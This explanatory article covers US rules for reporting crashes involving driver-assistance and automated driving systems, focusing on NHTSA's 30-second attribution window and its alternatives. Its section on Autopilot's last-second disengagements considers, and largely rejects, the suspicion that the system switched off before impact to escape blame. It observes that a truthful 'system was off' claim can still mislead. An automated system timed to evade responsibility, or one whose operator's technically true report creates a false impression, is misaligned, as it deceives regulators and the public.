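# Attribution Windows and Trigger Criteria in Mandatory AI Incident Reporting

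## What an incident reporting rule has to decide

Mandatory incident reporting legally requires companies to tell a public authority when something goes wrong with a product they make or a service they run. Airlines and makers of medical devices have had such duties for decades. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency responsible for vehicle safety, has required reports from companies whose cars do some or all of the driving. Lawmakers in the European Union and a few US states have written reporting rules for AI systems more broadly. Every such rule needs trigger criteria, the conditions an event must meet before a company has to report it. Regulators have to find out about other events some other way.

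A hypothetical but plausible crash shows the difficulty. A man is driving on an interstate while his car's driver-assistance system steers and holds the speed. Two seconds before the car reaches a line of stopped traffic, the system switches itself off and sounds a chime. The man brakes too late and hits the last truck in the line. His air bag inflates and an ambulance takes him to hospital. Because he alone is driving at the moment of impact, a record of that moment would show an ordinary rear-end collision.

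Whoever writes a reporting rule has to settle six questions about a crash like this:

1. Which systems and which companies does the rule cover?
2. What counts as an event?
3. What links the event to the system?
4. How much harm makes the event reportable?
5. What must the company know before its duty begins?
6. How soon must it report?

### One crash under the General Order

NHTSA sets its incident reporting requirements in Standing General Order 2021-01 (the General Order). The version now in force is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

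Whether the rule covers a crash depends first on the car's level of driving automation, on a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering society SAE maintains. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. At Level 2 it does both, and the driver must keep full attention on the road. A Level 3 car does all of the driving in some conditions, but the human must be ready to take over when the system prompts them to. A Level 4 car needs no human on standby as long as it stays within its limits, such as a particular city or fair weather. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems (ADS), and includes prototypes and cars with a safety operator on board. The man in the crash was using a Level 2 system, which the General Order covers. If he had been using only adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature,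 his carmaker would not have had to report the crash.

Only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order must report. These are vehicle manufacturers, makers of the automation equipment and software, and operators of ADS vehicles. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the order's paperwork burden, counts 106 of them. Drivers and independent dealers do not have to report. If a carmaker and its software supplier are both responsible for a vehicle, only one of them needs to report unless the other has materially different information.

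NHTSA requires the event to be a "crash", meaning a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car need not touch anything. If it brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a barrier, the automated car is involved because it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the crash. But if the man in the example had turned the wheel sharply and stopped safely on the shoulder, there would be no crash and no report, even though the system would have behaved the same way. This is somewhat at odds with NHTSA's original *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which said that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". NHTSA declined to add near-misses in 2026, saying they would increase the reporting burden. It can still investigate incidents without a crash if it learns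 of them from drivers' complaints or the press.

NHTSA's rule links a crash to the system by timing. The system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so this crash qualifies even though the system switched off two seconds before impact. If NHTSA had instead asked whether the system caused the crash, the carmaker would have had to judge, and it might honestly have blamed the driver for not paying attention.

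The air bag and the hospital trip are each severe enough to require a report. If the car had only been towed away, no report would be required for a Level 2 car, but one would be due within five days for an ADS. NHTSA says it treats ADS more strictly because such a system does all of the driving, which gives the agency more reason to watch it.

Unverified information from any source is enough to require a company to report, but companies may receive that information at different times. One carmaker might learn within minutes, over the car's data link, that an air bag deployed, while another, whose cars send no such data, might first hear of the crash in a lawsuit.

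The deadline is five calendar days from then. Less serious ADS crashes go into a report due by the fifteenth of the following month. In 2021 the deadline for the serious ones was one day. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which justifies the order to the White House budget office, gives the reasons for the change. Companies had complained that they needed staff on call every weekend and holiday, NHTSA's own follow-up often did not begin for several days, and in the agency's experience most companies contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes without waiting for the reporting process. The last reason depends on goodwill, since the order does not require that early contact. NHTSA still wanted a deadline of days rather than months because evidence disappears.

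### Why a report is not a finding of fault

A carmaker that reports the man's crash admits nothing about it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the data, explains that a company must file whether or not it has verified the information or agrees with it. NHTSA uses the report to decide whether to investigate the crash. The agency could conclude that the system has a safety defect and that the maker must recall it only after investigating. Most of the information needed to assign blame is missing at the reporting stage, and the order does not require the company to look for it.

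The contrast with NHTSA's older rules shows why it separated the two. Under its early warning regulations, as NHTSA describes them, manufacturers report deaths and injuries only if a third party has claimed or alleged a defect. They report quarterly, in a form that does not identify cars with automation. If the man in the example blamed himself, as drivers often do, nobody would allege a defect and the crash would never be reported. A rule that requires an allegation collects only the cases that somebody already suspects, which may well be the wrong ones to collect for a new technology.

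Companies can also report faster if they don't have to determine fault first. Establishing the cause of an incident would take weeks, and companies would have an incentive to take their time. NHTSA says it acts on allegations of a crash because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and that it rejected suggestions for an extra verification step partly because the step would cause delay.

Penalties under the order attach to silence. Failing to report on time, fully and truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series, according to NHTSA. Having a crash to report costs it nothing under the order. (A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must still notify the agency under a separate statute.)

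The number of reports a company files is a poor measure of how dangerous its cars are. NHTSA does not collect the number of vehicles on the road or the miles they drive, so a company with a large fleet and a good record can easily file more reports than one with a small fleet and a bad record. Companies know that the public still uses the data to judge how safe their cars are.

### Missed incidents and coincidental reports

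NHTSA wants to know whether the automation played a part in a crash. Finding out usually takes more than five days, so the criteria use facts a company can check quickly, such as whether the system was on and whether an air bag went off. These criteria produce both missed incidents, in which the system played a part but the rule doesn't require a report, and coincidental reports, which the rule requires even though the system had nothing to do with the event.

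If a distracted driver runs into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light, the taxi's operator must report the crash when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, though in most such cases the automation will have played no part. Below $1,000, the operator need not report it unless someone was hurt or another of the serious criteria applies. NHTSA set that limit in 2025 to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary one, but it acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is standing still. The limit might therefore also exclude crashes that the automation helped cause, such as a series of minor collisions with a taxi that stops in a live traffic lane where no human would stop.

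Critics have faulted the order as too broad or too weak. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026), writing as chief executive of Robo Shepherd Inc., objected that "crash" includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. NHTSA kept the definition because it wanted one that was broad and objective, so that companies would not have to make subjective judgments about what qualifies. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025), Consumer Reports complained that the latest version drops some previously required reports and does little about companies that fail to report.

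How far a rule should lean towards over-reporting depends on what each error costs, and only one of the costs is easy to estimate. NHTSA expects about 9,574 filings a year:

| Filing | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes, within five days | 3,704 |
| ADS crashes, within five days | 2,810 |
| ADS crashes, monthly | 2,615 |
| Updates to earlier five-day reports | 445 |

At roughly two hours each, the reports take the industry 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the rule. Two hours of staff time matters little compared with a defect that goes unnoticed in a large fleet, so on that basis alone a regulator should accept a great many coincidental reports. The better argument for a narrower rule is that NHTSA has to read what it receives, and it considers reports of minor "fender benders" less likely to contain information it can act on. It bases this on its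 experience with thousands of reports, not on a published count of which kinds led to investigations, so an outsider cannot easily check it.

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A longer window before the crash would catch more cases in which the system left the driver in trouble, but also more in which the driver had long since taken over. To reduce both errors at once, a rule needs a criterion that more closely reflects the system's part in the event. The obvious candidate is to ask the company whether its system contributed, but the company has the most to lose from the answer.

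### Other regimes

Four other reporting regimes are useful comparisons. US aviation rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, of any accident and of certain listed incidents, even if nobody suspects the aircraft was the cause.

The US Food and Drug Administration's medical device reporting system puts the main burden on manufacturers and requires only a weak judgment about cause. A manufacturer can file a report without admitting that its device caused harm.

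The EU AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, to report serious incidents. It has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, and New York has enacted a similar law. Both laws have to define what counts as an incident, because AI systems have no obvious reportable event like a vehicle crash.

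| Regime | Who reports | Link to the system | Least harm | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Order | Named manufacturers and ADS operators | Engaged within 30 seconds before the crash, or during it | Air bag, hospital trip, death or a struck pedestrian or cyclist; less for ADS | Unverified information arrives | Five days, or monthly |
| US aviation | Aircraft operator | Accident between boarding for flight and disembarking | Death, serious injury or substantial damage | The accident | Immediately |
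| US medical devices | Mainly the manufacturer | Device may have caused or contributed | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause them if it recurred | Manufacturer becomes aware | 30 days; five working days in urgent cases |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among others | Provider becomes aware | 15 days; less for the gravest |
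| California, frontier models | Developer | Listed kinds of event, such as loss of control of a model | Injury for some kinds, none for others | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

### The General Order's history and legal standing

NHTSA issued the General Order on June 29, 2021. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). An amendment that August moved filing to an online portal without changing the substance. The second amendment, issued in April 2023, took effect that May. Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* that it introduced a five-day report for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged".

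According to Consumer Reports, Reuters reported in late 2024 that one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended scrapping the programme. NHTSA kept it and issued the third amendment on April 24, 2025, effective June 16. The amendment replaced the one-day deadline and added a property damage threshold for minor ADS crashes, which previously had none. It also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly filings in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report.

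The order is legally unusual because NHTSA issued it under a statutory power to demand reports from particular companies, not as a regulation. As a result, it binds only the companies it names and has an end date. The original order was to run for three years. The 2023 and 2025 amendments each set a new term, and the current one runs for three years from issuance, to April 2028.

Codifying the order as a regulation would make it permanent. In its 2025 note *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, the law firm Honigman expected a proposal that November, possibly with a wider range of reportable incidents and a duty to disclose fleet sizes and mileage. November passed without a proposal. In May 2026, after fourteen public comments, NHTSA announced that it would keep the order in its current form and was still planning the rulemaking, under the identifier RIN 2127-AM63.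 The federal regulatory agenda of July 2026 listed the rule among the agency's ongoing rulemakings, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

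## Attribution windows: linking an event to a system by time

An event is linked to a system for reporting purposes if the system was in use during a set period, called the attribution window. The General Order's 30-second window is easy to apply to most crashes. For the others, whether the system was in use during the window depends on what NHTSA means by "commencement", "conclusion", "engaged" and "crash", and NHTSA has defined only "engaged" and "crash".

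### When a crash begins and ends

NHTSA's attribution window starts "30 seconds immediately prior to the commencement of the crash" and runs "through the conclusion of the crash". The system must have been engaged "at any time" in that window, so a driver who uses lane steering for only two seconds of it still meets this condition.

NHTSA defines a crash as a harmful physical impact, so the natural reading is that a crash commences at the first such impact, not when the tyres start to skid or the driver notices the danger. This works well for a single collision but can be ambiguous when there are several. Suppose a driver switches off the Level 2 system, and 28 seconds later the car scrapes a parked van. Six seconds after that, it hits a tree and the air bag inflates. If this is one crash, the system was engaged inside the window and the carmaker must report it. If it is two, the carmaker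 need not report either, because the scrape was too minor and the system had been off for 34 seconds when the car hit the tree. Most people would probably call this one crash, but the order sets no maximum gap between impacts, so a company could argue that it was two.

The end of the window matters much less, because a crash already qualifies if the system was on just before the first impact. Extending the window to the end of the crash adds only crashes in which the system was off for the 30 seconds before the first impact and then came on, or someone tried to switch it on, before the last impact. Such crashes, for example one in which the driver knocks the control stalk while the car is spinning, must be rare.

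### What counts as engaged

NHTSA's original order and its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) did not define "engaged", leaving the word to its ordinary meaning. Both loosely described the target as crashes that happen while a system is engaged "or immediately after it is in use". NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) added a definition, which the current order repeats word for word. "Engaged" now includes any attempt to transfer partial or full control to the system, even if the attempt is "rejected, aborted, or underway" during the window.

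A system might reject an attempt to engage it because it cannot find the lane markings. The driver might abort an attempt by pressing the button and then grabbing the wheel. If the car hits something before the transfer of control is complete, the attempt is still under way at the time of the crash.

A crash counts against a system that refused to switch on, because the driver may not have noticed the refusal. Someone who presses the button and misses the warning chime may relax their grip on a car that nobody is steering. Engineers call this mode confusion, and NHTSA cited it in 2026 when it kept the window at 30 seconds. The agency also cited the time that a handoff between human and machine takes, and the difficulty of comparing trends with earlier reports if the window changed. Counting failed attempts covers handoffs from the driver to the car, in addition to the handoffs back to the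 driver that the 30-second window covers.

NHTSA's definition of "engaged" refers to attempts to engage "an ADAS" (advanced driver assistance system), a term it defines as a Level 1 or Level 2 system. Under a literal reading, a driver whose car also has a Level 2 mode has engaged the Level 2 system by switching on plain adaptive cruise control ten seconds before a crash, but not by switching it on ten minutes before. NHTSA is unlikely to have meant this. The reporting criterion names only ADS and Level 2 systems, so the sensible reading is that the driver must have tried to engage one of those.

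NHTSA's public guide is simpler than the order, which is the binding text, and is slightly misleading on this point. The guide describes the test as whether the system was "in use" within 30 seconds of the crash, which most readers would take to exclude a rejected attempt.

### Involvement without contact

Contact is enough for a car to count as involved in a crash, however little the car did to cause it. Without contact, the car must have contributed, or allegedly contributed, through its "steering, braking, acceleration, or other operational performance".

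NHTSA's General Order links the system to a crash with contact by timing alone, but for a crash without contact it also requires that the car contributed. In 2021 several commenters told NHTSA that this requirement was ambiguous. NHTSA disagreed and cited a dictionary that defines "contribute" as "to play a significant part in making something happen", which is a modest causal test. An allegation of contribution is enough, so if another driver blames the automated car, the company does not have to decide whether the driver is right.

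A crash can count under the order when another vehicle hits the ADS vehicle, although the phrase "physically impacts" might suggest that the ADS vehicle has to do the hitting. NHTSA would not have needed to filter out minor crashes of this kind in its rules for monthly reports if being hit did not count.

### The window in aviation

US aviation rules also link events by time, but they tie the window to the flight rather than the accident. The eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, part of the federal code of regulations, covers occurrences "associated with the operation of an aircraft" from the time anyone boards intending to fly until everyone who boarded to fly has got off. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, uses the same window in Annex 13, its accident investigation standard. IFALPA's *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), a position paper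 from the international federation of airline pilots, quotes the Annex 13 text.

Because no one boards an unmanned aircraft, ICAO starts its window when the aircraft is ready to move for a flight and ends it when the aircraft has come to rest and its main propulsion system is off. The British government's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) includes the windows for both manned and unmanned aircraft. It also requires a physical connection between the aircraft and any injury, such as the injured person being on board or coming into contact with part of the aircraft, which the US definition does not state explicitly.

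The aviation window covers the whole flight, so it does not matter who or what was flying. If an airliner's autopilot disconnects, the crew lose control, and the aircraft hits the sea four minutes later, the operator must notify the investigators, and nobody has to work out whether the autopilot was still relevant. A 30-second rule limited to autopilots would exclude this accident. The rules differ because the regulators want different reports. Aviation investigators want to hear about every accident, and there are few enough for that to be practical. American drivers have millions of crashes a year, and NHTSA wants only those that might reveal something about the automation, so it needs a way to separate them from the rest.

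Aviation also has a window that runs forward from the accident, which makes death counts comparable between countries. Under the US rule, a fatal injury is one that "results in death within 30 days of the accident". A note to the ICAO definitions, reproduced in BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13* on the website of Malta's air accident investigator, gives the purpose as "statistical uniformity only", so the limit is not a judgment about what caused a later death. The cut-off also has little effect on whether an operator must notify anyone, since a person who dies five weeks after an accident will almost always have had a serious injury, which triggers notification by itself.

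A regulator uses a window before the event to determine whether the system was in use. If that window is too short, the regulator misses crashes in which the system played a part. It uses a window after the event to determine how much harm followed, and if that window is too short, it records some deaths as injuries.

The General Order has no forward window. A crash must "result" in a death or a hospital trip, but the order does not limit how many days later that can happen. In most cases this makes no difference, because the victim went to hospital and the company has already reported the crash. If the victim dies two months later, the company must update its report, because it has to keep the "highest severity alleged" field current. The missing limit matters when, for example, a Level 2 driver refuses an ambulance after a crash in which no air bag inflated, then dies at home eight days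 later. The crash becomes reportable when the carmaker learns of the death, provided that the crash caused it. Because the order sets no fixed period, somebody has to decide whether the crash caused the death.

### Six cases

Each case below is a crash on a public road in the United States that sends someone to hospital, so the harm is severe enough to report and only the link to the system is in doubt.

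Under NHTSA's order, a company does not have to report a crash if the system switched off 31 seconds before impact, but it does if the system switched off 29 seconds before. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels a little over half a mile in 31 seconds. The system might still have left the driver in a bad position, but the order makes no exception for that. In practice, applying the cutoff this precisely depends on the car's records, because few drivers could tell 31 seconds from 25 after a crash. NHTSA warns that many Level 2 cars can record little about whether the system was on, and that some crashes are missing from its data because the driver did not mention using the system in the last 30 seconds and nothing else showed it.

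*The driver takes control 20 seconds before impact and then makes a mistake.* For example, he might switch the system off to leave the interstate, slow down normally on the exit ramp, and run a red light at the bottom while looking at his phone. The company must still report the crash, which produces a coincidental report. Researchers who use the data have to remove such reports if they can identify them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, had this problem when it compared Level 4 vehicles with human drivers. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that it had to exclude a quarter of the records it examined because a person was driving manually, the event happened off public roads, or there was no crash. It gave no separate figure for manual driving, so the 30-second window may account for only a small share of these exclusions. IIHS asked NHTSA to also record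 the level of automation in use immediately before impact, which would let researchers separate these crashes without narrowing the rule.

If a driver tries to engage the system ten seconds before impact and it refuses, the company must report the crash. This has been clear since 2023. Under the 2021 wording, a company could reasonably have argued that a system that never switched on was never engaged. The 30-second limit also applies to attempts. If the system refused 35 seconds before the crash and the driver still believed it was steering, the company would not have to report, although the driver's confusion would be the same. Such cases are probably uncommon, because a car that nobody is steering rarely stays in its lane for half a minute.

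Suppose an automated car brakes hard and drives on untouched, but the two cars behind it collide with each other. That collision is the crash, and the 30 seconds run back from it. The system was engaged, so the company must report if the braking contributed or if anyone alleges that it did. The order does not require the braking to have been a mistake. If the car stopped for a child in the road, its braking may still have played a significant part in the collision, and the better reading is that the company should report. If the driver at the back was asleep and would have hit the car ahead at the next traffic light anyway, the company could fairly conclude that the braking was not significant. The larger difficulty is that the company may never hear of the crash, because its own records will show a hard stop and no impact.

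When another driver hits a stationary automated car, the company must report the crash if the system was engaged, since the rule does not require the car to have been moving. A driverless taxi waiting at a red light is still under the system's control, as is a Level 2 car stopped in a queue with its system holding the brakes. If the taxi had been parked with the system off for ten minutes, the company would not have to report. That is reasonable if the taxi was in a marked parking space, but less so if the system had left it jutting into a cycle lane.

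Companies that run driverless taxis employ staff who can help a car remotely. The definition of "engaged" does not mention these workers, so whether the company must report a crash depends on what the worker did. If he answered a question from the car, such as whether it could go round a road closure, the system was still driving and was therefore engaged. The company must report the crash, however long before it he gave the advice. If he took direct control of the steering and brakes, the system was presumably no longer engaged. The company must then report only if the system had been driving, or someone had tried to switch it back on, within the previous 30 seconds. On this reading, the order would not cover a crash in which a worker hit a pedestrian after driving for 45 seconds over a delayed video link. IIHS has asked NHTSA to distinguish remote operation from remote assistance in its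 data and to define both carefully. That would help people who analyse the reports, but the company still would not have to report the crash in the last example.

### Time as a substitute for judgement

The argument for a time-based test is that a company can apply it without judging its own product. If a car keeps good records, its log shows whether the system was on 12 seconds before the impact, and NHTSA can later obtain the same log and check the answer. Two companies with the same facts should reach the same result.

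Marsh proposed that NHTSA keep the 30-second window but add a causal test, requiring that the system "contributed to, failed to prevent, or could have mitigated the event". This would exclude the crash with the driver who ran the red light, and Marsh would also expressly exclude crashes in which someone else hits a stationary car. But NHTSA would often open an investigation to find out whether a system could have mitigated a crash. Under Marsh's test, the company would have to decide this within five days, and if it wrongly answered no, NHTSA would probably never learn of the crash.

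Even with a time limit, a company sometimes has to judge whether its car contributed to a crash without making contact, whether two impacts count as one crash, or whether a remote worker was driving or advising. These situations are unusual, whereas a causal test would require a judgement in every case.

A more serious objection is that the window ignores anything the system did earlier. Suppose a Level 2 system follows the wrong lane markings and takes a car onto a closed stretch of road. The driver switches it off, looks for a way out and hits a barrier 40 seconds later. The company need not report the crash, even though the system led the car there. The same is true if a driver's attention lapses during two hours of automated driving, and the driver then takes over, drives badly and crashes a minute later. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), wants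 NHTSA to cut the window to five seconds, which would exclude more such crashes.

Regulators could instead follow aviation and count any crash on a trip during which the system was engaged. For Level 2 cars this would probably capture too many crashes. According to the Alliance, steering assistance combined with adaptive cruise control was available in roughly half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year. If a driver used it only for the first mile of a long trip, a serious crash at the end would still have to be reported. Most of the crashes reported this way would be unrelated to the system, and the related ones would be harder to find.

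A window covering the whole trip is more attractive for driverless vehicles. A driverless taxi is under the system's control for nearly all of its working time, so such a window would add few reports. The definition for unmanned aircraft could be used almost unchanged, with the window opening when the vehicle is ready to move and closing when it has parked and shut down. Since that definition does not depend on who is in control, it would also cover the crash under a remote driver, but not the taxi that parked badly in the cycle lane and shut down before anyone hit it.

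NHTSA may still learn of crashes outside the window through drivers' complaints, the press or manufacturers' separate duty to report safety defects. According to NHTSA, a manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days of when it identified a safety defect, or should have identified one with reasonable diligence. This duty has no 30-second limit, so it would apply to the car on the closed road, but only once the company has recognised a defect in its own system, or should have. A single crash will seldom be enough to show one.

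## Handoffs just before a crash, and how long the window should be

Control of a car often passes from the system to the driver in the last few seconds before a crash, because the danger that leads to the crash tends to end the automation too. The length of the reporting window affects how many of these crashes NHTSA captures. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, and carmakers want five. When they debated the window in 2026, neither side cited figures on how many crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after a handoff.

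### Why control changes hands so late

Sometimes a driver assistance system reaches its limits and gives the driver almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 paper, describes tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes when this happened. One car issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

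In other cases the driver acts before the system disengages. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 20-second recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. They excluded takeovers they could not classify and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. In the remaining 6,206, the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. Among those with any braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged 65.6% of the time, though the typical gap was only 0.08 seconds. In these cases the driver's braking or steering probably switched the system off, as pressing the brake commonly does.

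Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and these volunteers may watch the road more closely than most drivers. However, about two-thirds of the clips show a carmaker's own system in use.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 43% of them, the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those fast approaches, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match. The researchers could not tell which component was responsible, but these discrepancies suggest that some drivers take over because the system has not registered what is in front of it.

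A driver can also turn off automated steering without noticing. Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, combines steering (Autosteer) with cruise control. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot. Investigators identified 111 in which the driver seemed to have cancelled Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on. A firm tug on the wheel was enough to do this. The car then kept its speed with nobody steering, and typically ran off the road.

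Finally, the system may give up control by itself as the collision becomes unavoidable. This is the case that has attracted the most suspicion.

### Autopilot's last second

In June 2022 NHTSA published its findings on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles on highways. The agency found that, on average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact" (*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). Fortune (2022) reported the figure the next day. A week later Boing Boing said that Autopilot turns itself off when it detects an imminent crash, and that this was why its involvement had gone unreported (*Tesla Autopilot involved in far more crashes than previously reported*, 2022).

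Designing Autopilot to switch off just before impact in order to hide crashes would have been clear gaming, but it would not have helped Tesla avoid reporting them. NHTSA had adopted its 30-second window a year earlier, so a switch-off in the last second did not excuse Tesla from reporting. It did not improve Tesla's published safety figures either, because the company said in its 2020 impact report that it counted any crash in which Autopilot had been deactivated within five seconds of impact. Tesla's *Safety Score*, which rates how well its customers drive, also groups the five seconds after the system disengages with the time it was on.

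Ordinary design is enough to explain why handoffs happen just before a crash. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. Collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In 82% of the 135 crashes in NHTSA's larger 2024 analysis, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Drivers who braked that late could have switched the system off themselves in the final second.

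A Level 2 system is also supposed to disengage when the driver wants control, since a car that resisted the driver's last-second braking would be worse. Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 dossier supporting European approval of its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), lists immediate disengagement at the driver's request among the duties of any Level 2 system.

This does not completely rule out gaming. NHTSA's word "aborted" suggests that Autopilot disengaged on its own in at least some of the crashes, and the agency did not publish how many of the 16 handoffs the driver initiated. But its investigators later studied logs and video from hundreds of crashes, and their 2024 analysis did not find that Tesla timed the switch-off to avoid blame. The defect they found was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and in December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering every model with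 the system.

Whatever Tesla intended, Boing Boing was right that a company can truthfully say Autopilot was off when the car crashed and still leave the public with a false impression. A reporting rule based only on the moment of impact would have the same flaw, so some window before the crash is necessary.

The 16 crashes do not help to choose between five seconds and 30, however. The average gap was under one second, so the gaps add up to less than 16 seconds, and at most three could have been as long as five. A five-second window would therefore have captured at least 13 of these crashes, and probably all 16, while a 30-second window would have captured them all. The case for a longer window has to rest on other crashes, in which the driver takes over and then fails to recover.

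### How long drivers take to recover

Most laboratory studies measure takeover time, which runs from when the car asks the driver to take over until the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers commonly define that input as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. The best-known figure, from a 2019 analysis of 520 published cases, is a mean of 2.72 seconds. The averages behind it range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers can respond faster in real cars than in simulators. Across 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded, the mean was 1.14 seconds.

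Some drivers take much longer than average to resume control, and Liang and colleagues warn that designers who plan for the average leave them too little time. The longest delays occur when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control in calm conditions, some of them while reading a newspaper. Wang and Zhou report that their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Most of these drivers had no reason to hurry, so the upper figure is weak evidence of how long drivers take in emergencies.

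Takeover time is also easy to misapply to the reporting window. NHTSA counts back from the crash to the moment the system disengaged. If the driver disengages it by braking, they have already responded, so takeover time is irrelevant to what follows. Takeover time matters when the system disengages first and the driver still has to notice, look up and act. In both cases, the window also has to cover the time the driver needs to regain control of the car.

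That second period is usually longer. *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* describes an experiment in which the car drifted 1.5 metres off course before it alerted the driver. Drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to return to a safe position. Those who had been reading, watching videos or filling in questionnaires needed at least half a second more. In another experiment, cited in the 2024 paper *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, some participants pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision.

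The longest estimate comes from a University of Leeds simulator study, *Transition to manual*, by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014). They switched the automation off either at regular intervals or once the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time, and tracked the drivers' eyes as well as the car. According to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, drivers at 70 miles an hour needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The paper's highlights give a figure of about 15 seconds. The two numbers probably reflect different measures, since a driver can be back in charge of a car well before the steering has settled.

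Setting the window at 40 seconds on this basis would be a mistake, because slightly unsteady steering is not a crash or even a near-miss. The Leeds drivers were also using a highly automated car that did not need constant supervision. A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, though in practice many do not, as the Autopilot crashes show. The study is better evidence that a handoff can affect driving for much longer than five seconds than it is of how often the effect is dangerous.

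Wang and Zhou come closer to that question because they recorded real traffic. For 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, they calculated the time to collision, meaning the seconds until impact if neither vehicle changed speed. The danger usually increased after the handoff. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after it was below the lowest in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handoff.

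They then estimated how long the danger lasted, treating it as over once the car had stopped gaining on the vehicle ahead, or the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, for at least a second. The median was 2.1 seconds, and 75.5% of cases were over within five, so about a quarter were still unresolved when a five-second window would have closed. This estimate assumes that cases where the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead would have ended much like the rest. An unresolved approach also does not mean a collision was close, since in many of these cases the driver may have been closing slowly on a car some distance away.

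The most direct evidence is in NHTSA's 2024 analysis. Of the 111 crashes in which the driver seemed to have cancelled Autosteer by accident, investigators studied 55 in detail, and 43 of those happened less than five seconds after the override. A five-second window would therefore have missed up to 12 of the 55, or 22%. The sample covers one kind of failure on one make of car, and it includes only crashes that someone had linked to Autopilot. Fewer people would have made that link if the driver crashed 20 seconds after taking over, so the true share of late crashes could be higher.

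### The carmakers' case for five seconds

In its letter of May 4, 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that NHTSA should use a five-second window because the European rule does and the Trump administration wants to align American car standards with foreign ones through mutual recognition. The Alliance did not base its argument on any of this research.

In Europe, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs the approval of Level 2 systems. It is a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation that the EU applies. Section 7.2.1.1 requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approved the car of any "safety-critical occurrence" it becomes aware of if the system was in "on" mode at the time or within the previous five seconds. The threshold for harm is an injury that needs medical assistance, or the deployment of an air bag or similar device.

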